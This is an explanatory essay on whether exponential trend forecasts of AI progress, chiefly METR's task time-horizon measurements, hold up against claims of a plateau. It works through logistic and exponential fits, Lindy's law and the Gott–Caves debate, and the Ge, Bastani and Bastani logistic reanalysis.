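# Can trend-based forecasts of AI progress be justified if progress may plateau?

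## What trend forecasts of AI progress do, and the charge against them

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by extending the curve of its past values. The most familiar example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Forecasters of artificial intelligence extend curves for the computing power used to train the largest models, their scores on standard tests, and the length of the tasks the models can finish. The forecast is the date when a curve reaches a level that matters, such as a month of a programmer's work.

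The usual objection to trend forecasts of AI progress is that no exponential lasts, so a forecast that extends one is worthless. This objection combines several claims, some plainly true and one not obviously true, and they are hard to judge without knowing how trend forecasts are made. A good example is the time horizon, the measure behind one of the most widely shared charts in the field.

### Measuring a time horizon

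METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its measure is based on how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled humans on the great majority. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, writing a short program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The team used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, they set the length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where they had no usable time, they estimated one.

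Then they ran each AI system on the same tasks, about eight times per task, and marked every run as a success or a failure. The typical result is near-certain success on tasks of a few seconds and mostly failure on tasks of many hours. Kwa and colleagues summarise it for each model with a logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a probability that falls smoothly from 1 towards 0:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

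Here t is how long the task takes a human, and the regression estimates h and β for each model. β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has an even chance of success.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply a β of roughly 1, so the odds of success are about h/t, the 50% horizon divided by the task's length. On a four-hour task, the odds are about one to four, or a 20% chance.

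The name misleads people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the system works, and that AI agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they finish. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

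So far there is no trend, only one number per model. To get the trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted each horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date and fitted a straight line:

log h = a + b × (release date)

On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means growth by a constant factor per unit of time, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by the line's slope, b. For the models studied, which were released between 2019 and early 2025, the estimated doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

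METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update, raised the number of tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time over the whole period is 196 days, though that fit keeps the old estimates for models from before 2023. It is 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days for those since 2024. The update estimates a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The horizon would have to double about five more times to reach one working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours.

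| Models used for the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon of one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The dates span 17 months even before considering a plateau. The choice of tasks also affects the forecast. The fit since 2023 gave a doubling time of 165 days on the old suite. It gives 131 days on the new one because the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR also had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the top end of the scale relies heavily on estimates.

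An error in the growth rate shifts a forecast much more than an error in the starting point. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an older model, OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, a one-month horizon is eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Halving the starting horizon would delay the date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. The growth rate seems to be the more reliable of the two estimates, which is some reassurance for people who extrapolate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty in the human times hardly changes it, although Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of human time are not always equally hard steps for an AI.

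### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

The argument about plateaus is an argument about which curve the horizon follows. Start every curve at one hour, write t for the time since then and T for the doubling time, and the three candidates look like this:

- Exponential growth: y = 2^(t/T). The quantity grows by a constant factor per unit of time.
- Logistic growth: y = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t/T)). The curve begins almost exponentially and flattens towards a ceiling K, which it never passes.
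- Hyperbolic growth: y = D / (D − t). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve becomes infinite at the date D.

With a ceiling of 100 hours for the logistic curve, and an infinite value after ten doubling times for the hyperbolic one, the values in hours are:

| Time, in units of T | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
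| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | infinite |

For the first two doubling times, the exponential and logistic curves stay within about 3% of each other. The logistic curve reaches its inflection point, at half its ceiling, after about 6.6 doubling times. After that, it grows by less in each period than in the one before.

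Kwa and colleagues give a reason to take the hyperbolic curve seriously. A system able to do everything human experts can do, at the required success rate, would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some stage have grown faster than exponentially. On the data up to March 2025, though, hyperbolic and linear curves both fitted poorly, while the exponential curve accounted for at least 96% of the variation.

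METR's measurement and the critics' forecast use different logistic curves. The curve in METR's measurement describes a single model and plots its chance of success against task length. It stays between 0 and 1 because it plots a probability. It contains no dates and implies nothing about the future, so by using it METR does not concede that progress will level off. The critics' curve for AI progress plots the time horizon against the date, and they have to defend its ceiling as a claim about the world.

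### Three claims in one slogan

In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the slogan "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids" in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, here the logistic one. People who repeat the slogan may mean that no growth lasts forever, that a fitted exponential cannot represent an end to the growth, or that AI is about to hit a plateau, where progress stops or almost stops.

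Alexander grants that no growth lasts for ever. An epidemic grows exponentially until it runs short of people to infect. Training AI takes chips, electricity and money, and the supply of each is finite. Continued growth would also make the time horizon impractical to measure. Starting from 320 minutes and doubling every 196 days, it would pass 80,000 hours, roughly a forty-year career, in about seven and a half years, and nobody is going to time a human expert on a task longer than that. Exponential growth in this measure could end with the horizon becoming infinite, which is possible in principle, as well as by flattening.

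In the scholarly literature, the charge is a more technical complaint about the fitted curve. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues cover the main ways of forecasting AI that matches humans at most economically valuable work. They count trend extrapolation's basis in observable data as a strength, but write that it assumes continuity and "cannot predict discontinuities (breakthroughs or plateaus)". They rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and specific predicted dates as a weak one.

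The complaint is algebraically correct. The fitted line has two parameters, a and b, and neither is a ceiling, so the forecast rises forever whatever the data. The error bars cover only the uncertainty about a and b. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for the one-month horizon. They stated that it left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and that most of their uncertainty came from those two sources. Anyone who quotes the interval without this caveat is making a naive projection, which means extrapolating without stating how far ahead the projection reaches, how likely the trend is to change, or what result would count against it.

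A defender of trend forecasts can answer that an exponential is a local model, which describes the period covered by the data and perhaps a bit beyond, and that adding a ceiling without any idea where it lies may make the forecast worse. That seems right for short forecasts and much less so for long ones. Sarma and colleagues also mention breakthroughs alongside plateaus, so the missing parameter makes a forecast overconfident but does not show whether it will be too high or too low. The RAND review largely assumes that the current trajectory will persist, at varying rates, while listing ways in which it might not: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash, or regulation.

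Of these claims, only the remaining one, that a plateau is near, would undermine a forecast for the next few years. It doesn't follow from the others. It was just as true in 2019, when METR's series begins, that growth must end, and anyone who had concluded from this that a plateau was imminent would have been wrong. Since the premise is equally true every year, it can't show that a plateau is near now.

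Suppose the critics are right that the horizon follows a logistic curve, and start from o1, which was eight doublings short of a one-month horizon. If the ceiling is 1,670 hours, ten times the target, the curve reaches one month only 33 days later than the exponential would. If the ceiling is twice the target, the delay is one doubling time, about seven months. The forecast fails altogether only if the ceiling is one month or below. So a critic who accepts all the premises about finite growth still has to show that the ceiling is low, and the slogan doesn't help with that.

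People do offer such evidence. Sarma and colleagues discuss it separately, as a "plateau and insufficiency" position about the limits of current methods and the finite stock of human-written text. Whether or not the evidence is good, it concerns AI in particular, and the general behaviour of exponentials adds little to it.

### Slowdowns, plateaus and full marks

Many predictions that the curve will bend are predictions of a slowdown, in which progress continues at a lower rate, rather than a plateau. If the doubling time went from 131 days back to 196, the line on METR's chart would become visibly less steep, and some people would surely call the curve a sigmoid. But the time horizon would still be growing 3.6-fold a year.

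*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast written after the January 2026 update, predicts a slowdown. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reason it gives is that developers could raise spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, very fast while it was a small part of total spending, but can't once it is a sizable part. The same forecast has a median of three years until human-level AI. Kwa and colleagues had raised the related possibility that this training might give a one-time boost because the easy gains come first. A slowdown can still make a predicted date wrong by years. In the o1 example, doubling the doubling time added nearly five years. But a claim that progress will slow needs different evidence from a claim that it will plateau,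 and supports different conclusions.

Tests can also make progress appear to plateau, because scores capped at 100% have to flatten however fast the models are improving. The RAND review's standard example is MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since then, many leading models have clustered in the high 80s, near the level of human experts. The resulting S-curve is evidence of the exam's limit rather than a limit to AI progress.

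The time horizon avoids part of this problem because hours have no maximum, but the tasks used to measure it do have a maximum length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and since May METR's public page has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model succeeds at almost everything, the point where its success would drop to 50% lies beyond most of the tasks and must be extrapolated. Saturation therefore tends to show first as a wide error bar. On the old suite, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and doubling the number of long tasks brought that down to 2.3 times. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) sets out METR's November 2026 update, which added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon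 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the claim that some capabilities were still on an exponential path.

People who take a possible plateau seriously disagree about what forecasters should do, and they fall roughly into three camps. Some hold that, without a good understanding of what produces a trend, forecasters should by default expect it to continue for a while. Others expect progress to slow because they think the resources or methods behind it are already running into limits. A third group would rather forecast the drivers of progress, such as computing power, money, data and new methods, and work out from those how long progress can continue.

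## The case for expecting a trend to continue by default

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay is probably the clearest defence of expecting a trend to continue by default. He starts from the point that we can be certain a trend will end without knowing when. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted that trends in birth rates and solar power were about to flatten, but the trends continued for years.

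Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process that produces it. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads, how soon patients recover and how many people can catch it can estimate when the epidemic will level off. Nobody understands AI that well. Forecasters know a fair amount about what data centers cost and how quickly companies can build them. They know less about how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and very little about why models improve so regularly with scale or whether they might stop doing so.

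Alexander argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level either has a model of the causes or is treating AI as a black box. If they have a model, they should be able to say what it assumes about data centers and algorithms, and where existing work, such as the AI Futures Timeline Model, goes wrong. If they are treating AI as a black box, they need a reason to depart from the default expectation for a black box. Alexander suggests Lindy's law as that default, under which a process will continue for about as long as it already has.

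It seems fair to demand that of someone who has only the slogan about sigmoids. But someone who claims that the trend *will* reach the level is also claiming that it will last long enough, and should give a reason too. How well Lindy's law provides one depends on how long the trend has already lasted and how much longer it would need to continue.

### From the Berlin Wall to a 22% chance

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He knew little about East-West relations, but he could see nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he reasoned that he had a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of the Wall's life (*A grim reckoning*, Gott 1997). The Wall would last another three times its current age if he was there at the start of that period, and another third of its current age if he was there at the end. This gave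 even odds that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Gott published the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the idea that observers should not assume they occupy a special place.

The general version takes three lines. Let a be the trend's present age and L its total life, which we don't know. If we are observing it at a random moment, the fraction a/L is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t longer if L is at least a + t, which is the same as a/L being at most a/(a + t). A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has a probability x of falling below x, so:

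P(the trend lasts at least t longer) = a / (a + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in May 2026. The chance that it lasts at least another two years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or 22%, the figure in the essay. The chance that it lasts at least another seven years is one half, so the median remaining time is seven years.

Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but the average under this rule is infinite. The mean is the sum of the chances of surviving past each future moment, and the sum of 7/(7 + t) over all future times grows without limit because small chances of enormous lifetimes dominate it. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the median and the mean remaining life cannot both always equal the present age, so anyone who uses the law has to choose one. If the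 mean is to be seven years, the survival formula becomes (7/(7 + t))², and the median falls to just under three years. Alexander's 22% chance of an end within two years comes from the median version, so "on average" is just loose wording, but the mean version nearly doubles that chance to 40%.

The median version also favors expecting the trend to continue until AI can do month-long tasks, but it is neutral on career-long tasks. At METR's doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, the time horizon reaches one working month in July 2028. That was a little over two years away when Alexander wrote, and the rule gives a 76% chance that the trend lasts until then. A horizon of a forty-year career was about seven years away, and the rule gives a 50% chance that the trend lasts that long.

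### Which trend, and since when?

Whoever fits the trend line has to choose when the trend began, since a trend has no clear start date like a Broadway play's opening night, and that choice changes the forecast.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Median time remaining | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
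| Early 2024 | 2.4 years | 2.4 years | 45% |

Alexander mentions both of the earlier dates and admits that choosing 2019 is fairly arbitrary. The last row raises a bigger problem. METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, less than half the figure for the whole period, and many people read this as a change of pace. As Alexander words it, the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape. If the speed-up was real, the count starts in 2024, and the chance that the trend lasts another two years is about 45%.

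The two figures can both be right because they describe different events. If the doubling time went back from 89 days to 196, the fast trend would have ended while the slower one continued. "The trend will probably continue" is therefore a forecast only if we specify which trend. Anyone who uses the rule to defend a date has to apply it to the growth rate that produced the date, and the earliest dates come from the newest and least secure trend.

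The rule also doesn't indicate the direction of a break. A trend can break by accelerating, as this one seems to have done in 2024. The 22% or 45% therefore covers every kind of break, and the chance of a plateau within two years must be lower than either figure. This strengthens Alexander's case against people who expect AI to stall soon, but it doesn't make predicted dates more accurate, because an acceleration would also make those dates wrong.

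### Caves's objection

The physicist Carlton Caves argues in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that Gott's derivation fails. He accepts that something found in progress at a random moment is equally likely to be at any point in its life, but says this holds only until we learn its age.

Imagine a large collection of trends, all caught at random moments. About half of them are in the first half of their lives, however long trends usually last. Now pick out the ones that are exactly seven years old. What share of these will reach nine? That depends on how long such trends tend to last, and the argument about random moments contains nothing on the subject. If S(x) is the probability that a trend lasts at least x years, the correct formula is:

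P(the trend lasts at least t longer, given age a) = S(a + t) / S(a)

This agrees with Gott's rule only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x, at least for lifetimes beyond the present age. Caves shows that this condition amounts to knowing of no typical time scale, past or future, for the thing in question. When there is an obvious time scale, the rule gives silly answers. For example, it would give a woman on her fiftieth birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

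Caves challenged Gott to bet on his rule. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, picked the six older than ten, and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gives each dog a 50% chance of living that long, and Caves offered two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, but Gott declined. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six dogs had since died, so Caves would have won every bet.

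Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replies that the rule is meant for a random dog, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He also reports that, of the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his 1993 paper came out, about 94.5% left office within the range he gave with 95% confidence. This is not a demanding test, because the range runs from 1/39 of the time already served to 39 times it.

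The record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ord proves that if you guess throughout a person's life that they will live as long again as they already have, half of your guesses will be too high and half too low. This is true for any pattern of lifespans, including human ones, for which the guess is terrible. A good score across a random sample follows from the arithmetic of random sampling, so it can't show that the rule works for one particular thing whose age we know, as a forecast about AI requires.

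### A better foundation for the default

Caves's objection refutes the derivation, but the conclusion could still be true. Monton and Kierland defend a weaker claim in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006). They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers walking through a park full of them, where a clock beside each geyser shows how long it has been erupting. If one clock reads ten minutes and another ten years, it would be odd not to expect the second geyser to go on for longer. They limit the claim to cases where nobody has other information about how long the process lasts, so they would not apply it to a university class, because everyone knows when classes end.

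Ord supports this intuition without assuming a random visit. Suppose a trend has the same chance of breaking every year, but we don't know what that chance is. If the chance were high, the trend would probably have broken by now, so each year the trend survives is evidence that the chance is low. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a version of this in the early nineteenth century. If every value of the annual chance is equally likely at the start, then after n years without a break, the chance of a break in the next year is 1/(n + 2). After seven years that is 11%, and the chance of a break within two years is 20%, close to Alexander's 22%.

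In continuous time the match becomes exact in the long run. With a constant risk k, the chance of surviving to time x is e^(−kx). Averaging this over every k between 0 and some maximum K gives:

S(x) = (1 − e^(−Kx)) / (Kx)

When Kx is large, S(x) is nearly 1/(Kx), and dividing S(a + t) by S(a) again gives a/(a + t). So Lindy's law can follow from our ignorance of the risk that the trend will end, even if the trend is no less likely to end at seven years old than it was at one.

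Ord's derivation depends on how the risk of ending changes with age. If the risk rises in proportion to age, a weaker form of the effect remains, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 40% instead of 22%. If the risk rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in later human life, the effect disappears, and a greater age can mean less time left. The derivation also requires some chance that the risk is arbitrarily close to zero. Otherwise, the effect fades over time.

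Unlike a book staying in print, the AI trend needs more chips, electricity and money each year, so its risk of ending presumably rises as those demands approach what the world can supply. That makes 22% look more like the low end of a range than a neutral starting point, at least for the part of the trend that depends on spending.

### How ignorant are we?

The rule is least believable when applied far into the future. For a trend that is seven years old, it gives a 10% chance of lasting at least another 63 years. If the time horizon doubled every 196 days for that long, it would reach tasks that take a human expert more than 10³² years. I doubt that anyone would give this a 10% chance, because we know that the supplies behind the trend are finite, which the rule doesn't take into account.

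By Caves's standard, then, the rule doesn't apply to the AI trend as a whole. The forum post *The tables have turned on ai sceptics* makes a similar complaint without the mathematics.

 

Nobody extrapolates Tesla's fastest years of growth until the company accounts for the whole world economy, because we understand what would stop it. Whether AI revenue keeps climbing depends on the technology, and *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* says the answer "is not in the chart".

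Gott has a reasonable answer to part of this. He uses a scale-free starting point because he doesn't know the scale, and he accepts that better information should narrow the range. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, Gott's rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Adding the two-term limit and the record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton left after 2,795 more days. Both ranges included the actual figure, but only the narrower one would have been much use for planning, and almost all of the improvement at the top end came from knowing the term limit.

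No rule fixes when AI progress must end. Chips and money are finite, but if we don't know when they will run short, their limits give us good reason to rule out the trend continuing for a very long time and much weaker reason to change our estimate of the chance that it breaks in the next two years. Ord makes the related point that the Lindy effect may often hold only within a limited range. Expecting the trend to continue is therefore only a starting estimate for the next few years, and any decent evidence about causes should override it.

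Gott's formula also assumes that people observe the trend at a random moment. He would not use it at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. People ask how long AI progress will last because it has recently been fast, so their timing isn't random either. It is hard to tell which way this biases the answer, because attention might be greatest early, while the technology is new, or late, at the height of a boom.

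### When the curve deserves more trust than the explanation

So far, extrapolation has been a fallback for people who don't understand what causes a trend. Some of its defenders go further and argue that extrapolating can be more reliable than forecasting from a partial understanding of the causes. This stronger claim matters more for AI, where forecasters do have a partial understanding.

The argument starts from the observation that trends often outlast their original drivers. People who expect a curve to flatten may correctly point out that its driver has limits. For example, transistors can shrink only so far, and companies will run short of good training text. But in these cases, when the driver runs out, something else takes over and the curve continues, so their forecast is wrong even though they were right about the mechanism.

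Careful people repeatedly make this mistake because today's obstacles are easy to describe, while the ways around them often haven't been invented yet and so don't appear in the analysis. The drivers that analysts can name may also be products of something broader, such as a large reward for whoever keeps the improvement going. If so, a list of drivers is nearly always incomplete, and a forecast based on it will tend to predict an end too early. The past curve already reflects the effects of all the drivers, including any that nobody has identified.

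Defenders of trend extrapolation argue that forecasters should treat a trend as some evidence about the future, alongside their account of its causes. They don't claim that extrapolation works for everything. For example, a baby that doubles its weight in a few months will not weigh trillions of pounds by the age of ten.

In that mild form, the claim is hard to reject, and the disagreement is about how much weight past trends deserve. Critics ask which trends the good record comes from. Someone who extrapolated Spain's economic growth in 2009 could have been badly wrong about the next ten years. World population growth looked exponential for a long time, but the growth rate peaked about sixty years ago, and since then growth has been closer to linear, at roughly a billion people every 12 years.

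Spain also shows a gap in the argument, because the causes that analysts overlook can hold a quantity back as well as push it up, and Spaniards had strong incentives to keep their economy growing. The argument favors continuation only if the overlooked causes mostly help. This is plausible where many well-funded teams are pursuing the same goal by different methods, since only one of them has to find a way past each obstacle, but much less plausible where every method depends on the same scarce input.

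Another difficulty is that new methods may not arrive promptly, even if they always replace exhausted ones eventually. AI research went through two long periods of reduced funding and interest, usually dated 1974–80 and 1987–2000. Defenders reply that these "AI winters" are hard to see on a graph of computer chess strength, which kept rising. That is a fair reply for chess, but one ability can improve steadily during years of disappointment in the field as a whole, so it matters which curve a forecast extends.

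## The case that progress is already bending

The most developed argument that AI progress is already levelling off uses the same data as METR's forecast. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons, where METR fitted an exponential one. The logistic curve has already passed its inflection point. The three University of Pennsylvania researchers released their preprint in February 2026, and a later version became a position paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

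### One logistic curve through 15 models

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR labels as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve for the time horizon, h, is:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × (release date) + δ₂)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for a model's chance of success, but applied to calendar time. The ceiling is γ, while δ₁ and δ₂ set how steeply the curve rises and when it turns. A computer searches for the three values that minimize the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the curve and the horizons of the 15 models.

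The best fit puts the inflection point on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so we can estimate the ceiling from models released around that date. METR estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and about 137 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. A curve that runs close to both has a ceiling of very roughly three to four hours, which is a far more specific claim than that growth must end some day. Ge and colleagues are more cautious. They write that a plateau is not certain, but that recent progress lies on the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

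Ge and colleagues present their result as a correction to METR, which they say fitted a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future. The appendix to METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), contains no such estimate. Kwa and colleagues argue there that with only 11 frontier models, a curve with more parameters would probably overfit. They add that without evidence of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". METR declined to estimate an inflection point, so the disagreement is about whether anyone should try.

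### Base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues offer a reason why progress should flatten, which a single curve does not provide. They split an AI system's ability into two technologies, the base model and reasoning. The base model's ability comes from its size and the text it trains on. Reasoning comes from further training, in which the model learns to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024. On this account, base models improved exponentially until scaling them up became too expensive, and reasoning then kept overall ability rising.

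Their formula multiplies the two:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

For a model without reasoning, the bracket equals one and the horizon depends only on the base. If reasoning raises the bracket to five, a 10-minute base gives a 50-minute horizon, and a 20-minute base gives a 100-minute horizon. Ge and colleagues multiply the terms because they think reasoning requires a strong base model and greatly increases what that model can do.

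Each term follows its own logistic curve over time. The team fitted this two-part model to the AI systems' chances of success on METR's tasks, rather than directly to their horizons. The base term reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning term on 6 June 2026, about four months after the preprint.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) independently supports the idea that reasoning drove the recent gains. It compares trends on four measures of capability and finds strong evidence of acceleration on three, driven by reasoning models. But this acceleration fits poorly with the claim that overall progress is already bending.

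The evidence that base models have levelled off is weaker. Six of the 15 models came out after November 2024, and all six were trained in reasoning. The data therefore contain little or no information about base ability on its own after the supposed turning point, and the split between the two terms depends heavily on the shapes that Ge and colleagues assumed for them. The reasoning term's inflection point is also more than six months later than the newest model in the data.

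The two results also differ on timing. The single logistic curve reaches its inflection point in June 2025, while the two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence that progress has already passed its inflection point is relying on the single curve, which, unlike the two-part model, has no explanation behind it.

### Why staggered S-curves can look exponential

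Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about technologies whose effects multiply together. They assume that each technology follows a logistic curve of the same steepness and that the curves' inflection points come at regular intervals.

If three technologies each initially grow by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, their product grows about 20-fold per unit of time while all three are growing (2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7 ≈ 20). That rate falls to about 7-fold once the earliest technology levels off, and to 2.7-fold once the next one does. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can grow at most another fourfold.

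This gives rapid growth while some components are still improving, followed by a plateau. But the growth rate falls each time a component levels off, so the line on a logarithmic chart gradually bends. The line stays straight only if new technologies keep being added or the later ones improve faster.

Airspeed records had a similar history. According to Astral Codex Ten, there were three or four generations of engine technology, beginning with propellers, and each improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop a successor to the ramjet.

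Defenders of trend extrapolation could accept all of this, because the theorem describes how a trend can outlast each of its drivers, which is their own argument. The plateau appears because the theorem assumes a fixed number of technologies, and we can't derive that number for AI from the mathematics.

### Minutes or multiples

Ge and colleagues compare five curves by mean squared error. They give no unit, but it must be minutes squared, since the horizons in their data reached only about three hours. The square root is therefore roughly the typical error in minutes.

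| Curve | What the fitting procedure tries to match | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons in minutes | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, logistic terms | Success on tasks | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, flexible terms | Success on tasks | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponential terms | Success on tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

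The single logistic curve's error is about one-twelfth that of METR's curve, but Ge and colleagues warn against reading much into this. They measured every error on the same data they used to fit the curves, so none of the curves has passed an out-of-sample test. Their curves also have more parameters than METR's, which makes a close fit easier. They call the comparison "not fair" because the fitting procedures optimise different things.

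The last caveat is the most damaging. Suppose a curve puts GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds when the measured value is two seconds. The estimate is ten times too high, but the error is only 0.3 minutes, which adds 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. If the curve also overestimates GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 10%, that adds about 188. Measured in minutes, then, the 10% error counts about 2,000 times as much as the tenfold error. On METR's logarithmic scale, the tenfold error counts nearly 600 times as much as the 10% error.

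Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models, so a curve can fit the first four years of data very badly and still have the lowest error. METR's exponential is fitted to get the ratios right across the whole period, but this measure penalizes it for missing the last few models by some minutes. The team fitted only one of the five curves, the single logistic, to minimize the error shown in the table.

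The table shows how much this matters. The two-part logistic model turns into the single logistic curve if its reasoning term shrinks to almost nothing, so it should never fit worse when both have the same target. Yet its error is seven times as large. The two-part exponential model can likewise reproduce METR's exponential, but its error is eight times as large. In both pairs, the gap must come from the fitting procedure rather than the shape of the curve. The comparison among the three two-part models is fairer because Ge and colleagues fitted them all to success on tasks. There the logistic version clearly beats the exponential one, although the score is still in minutes.

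The bend seems to come from a handful of models. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, the horizon rose from about 110 to 137 minutes, a pace at which doubling takes roughly a year. Such a lull looks like the start of a plateau if the fitted curve gives most weight to the newest models, but like noise if a straight line is fitted to the logarithms of six years of data.

This makes the choice of models important too. METR published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but that model is not among the 15. Its horizon on METR's newer set of tasks is 320 minutes. If a curve had predicted 170 minutes, that one miss would have raised the mean squared error from 27 to about 1,400. (Later models overshot the curve as well, and Astral Codex Ten gives the paper first place in a list of sigmoids that people announced too early.)

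The newest estimates are also the least settled. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. For a horizon of 137 minutes, 20% is 27 minutes, about five times the single logistic curve's typical error.

Measuring in minutes has some merit. Whether progress is flattening now depends on recent models, and GPT-2's two-second time horizon hardly seems relevant. Logarithms aren't neutral either, since Fithian found that equal multiples of human time are not equally hard steps for an AI. But someone who distrusts the early data can drop them and still use logarithms, as METR does in its fits to recent models. Those fits show doubling times getting shorter, whereas on a logistic curve the doubling time should lengthen from the start, and the growth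 rate should have halved by the inflection point.

The weaker claim that the data are consistent with a plateau still holds. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports a separate analysis of METR's task results in which a curve with a ceiling fits about as well as one without. The fit doesn't show where any ceiling would be, since small changes in the data can move the estimate enormously.

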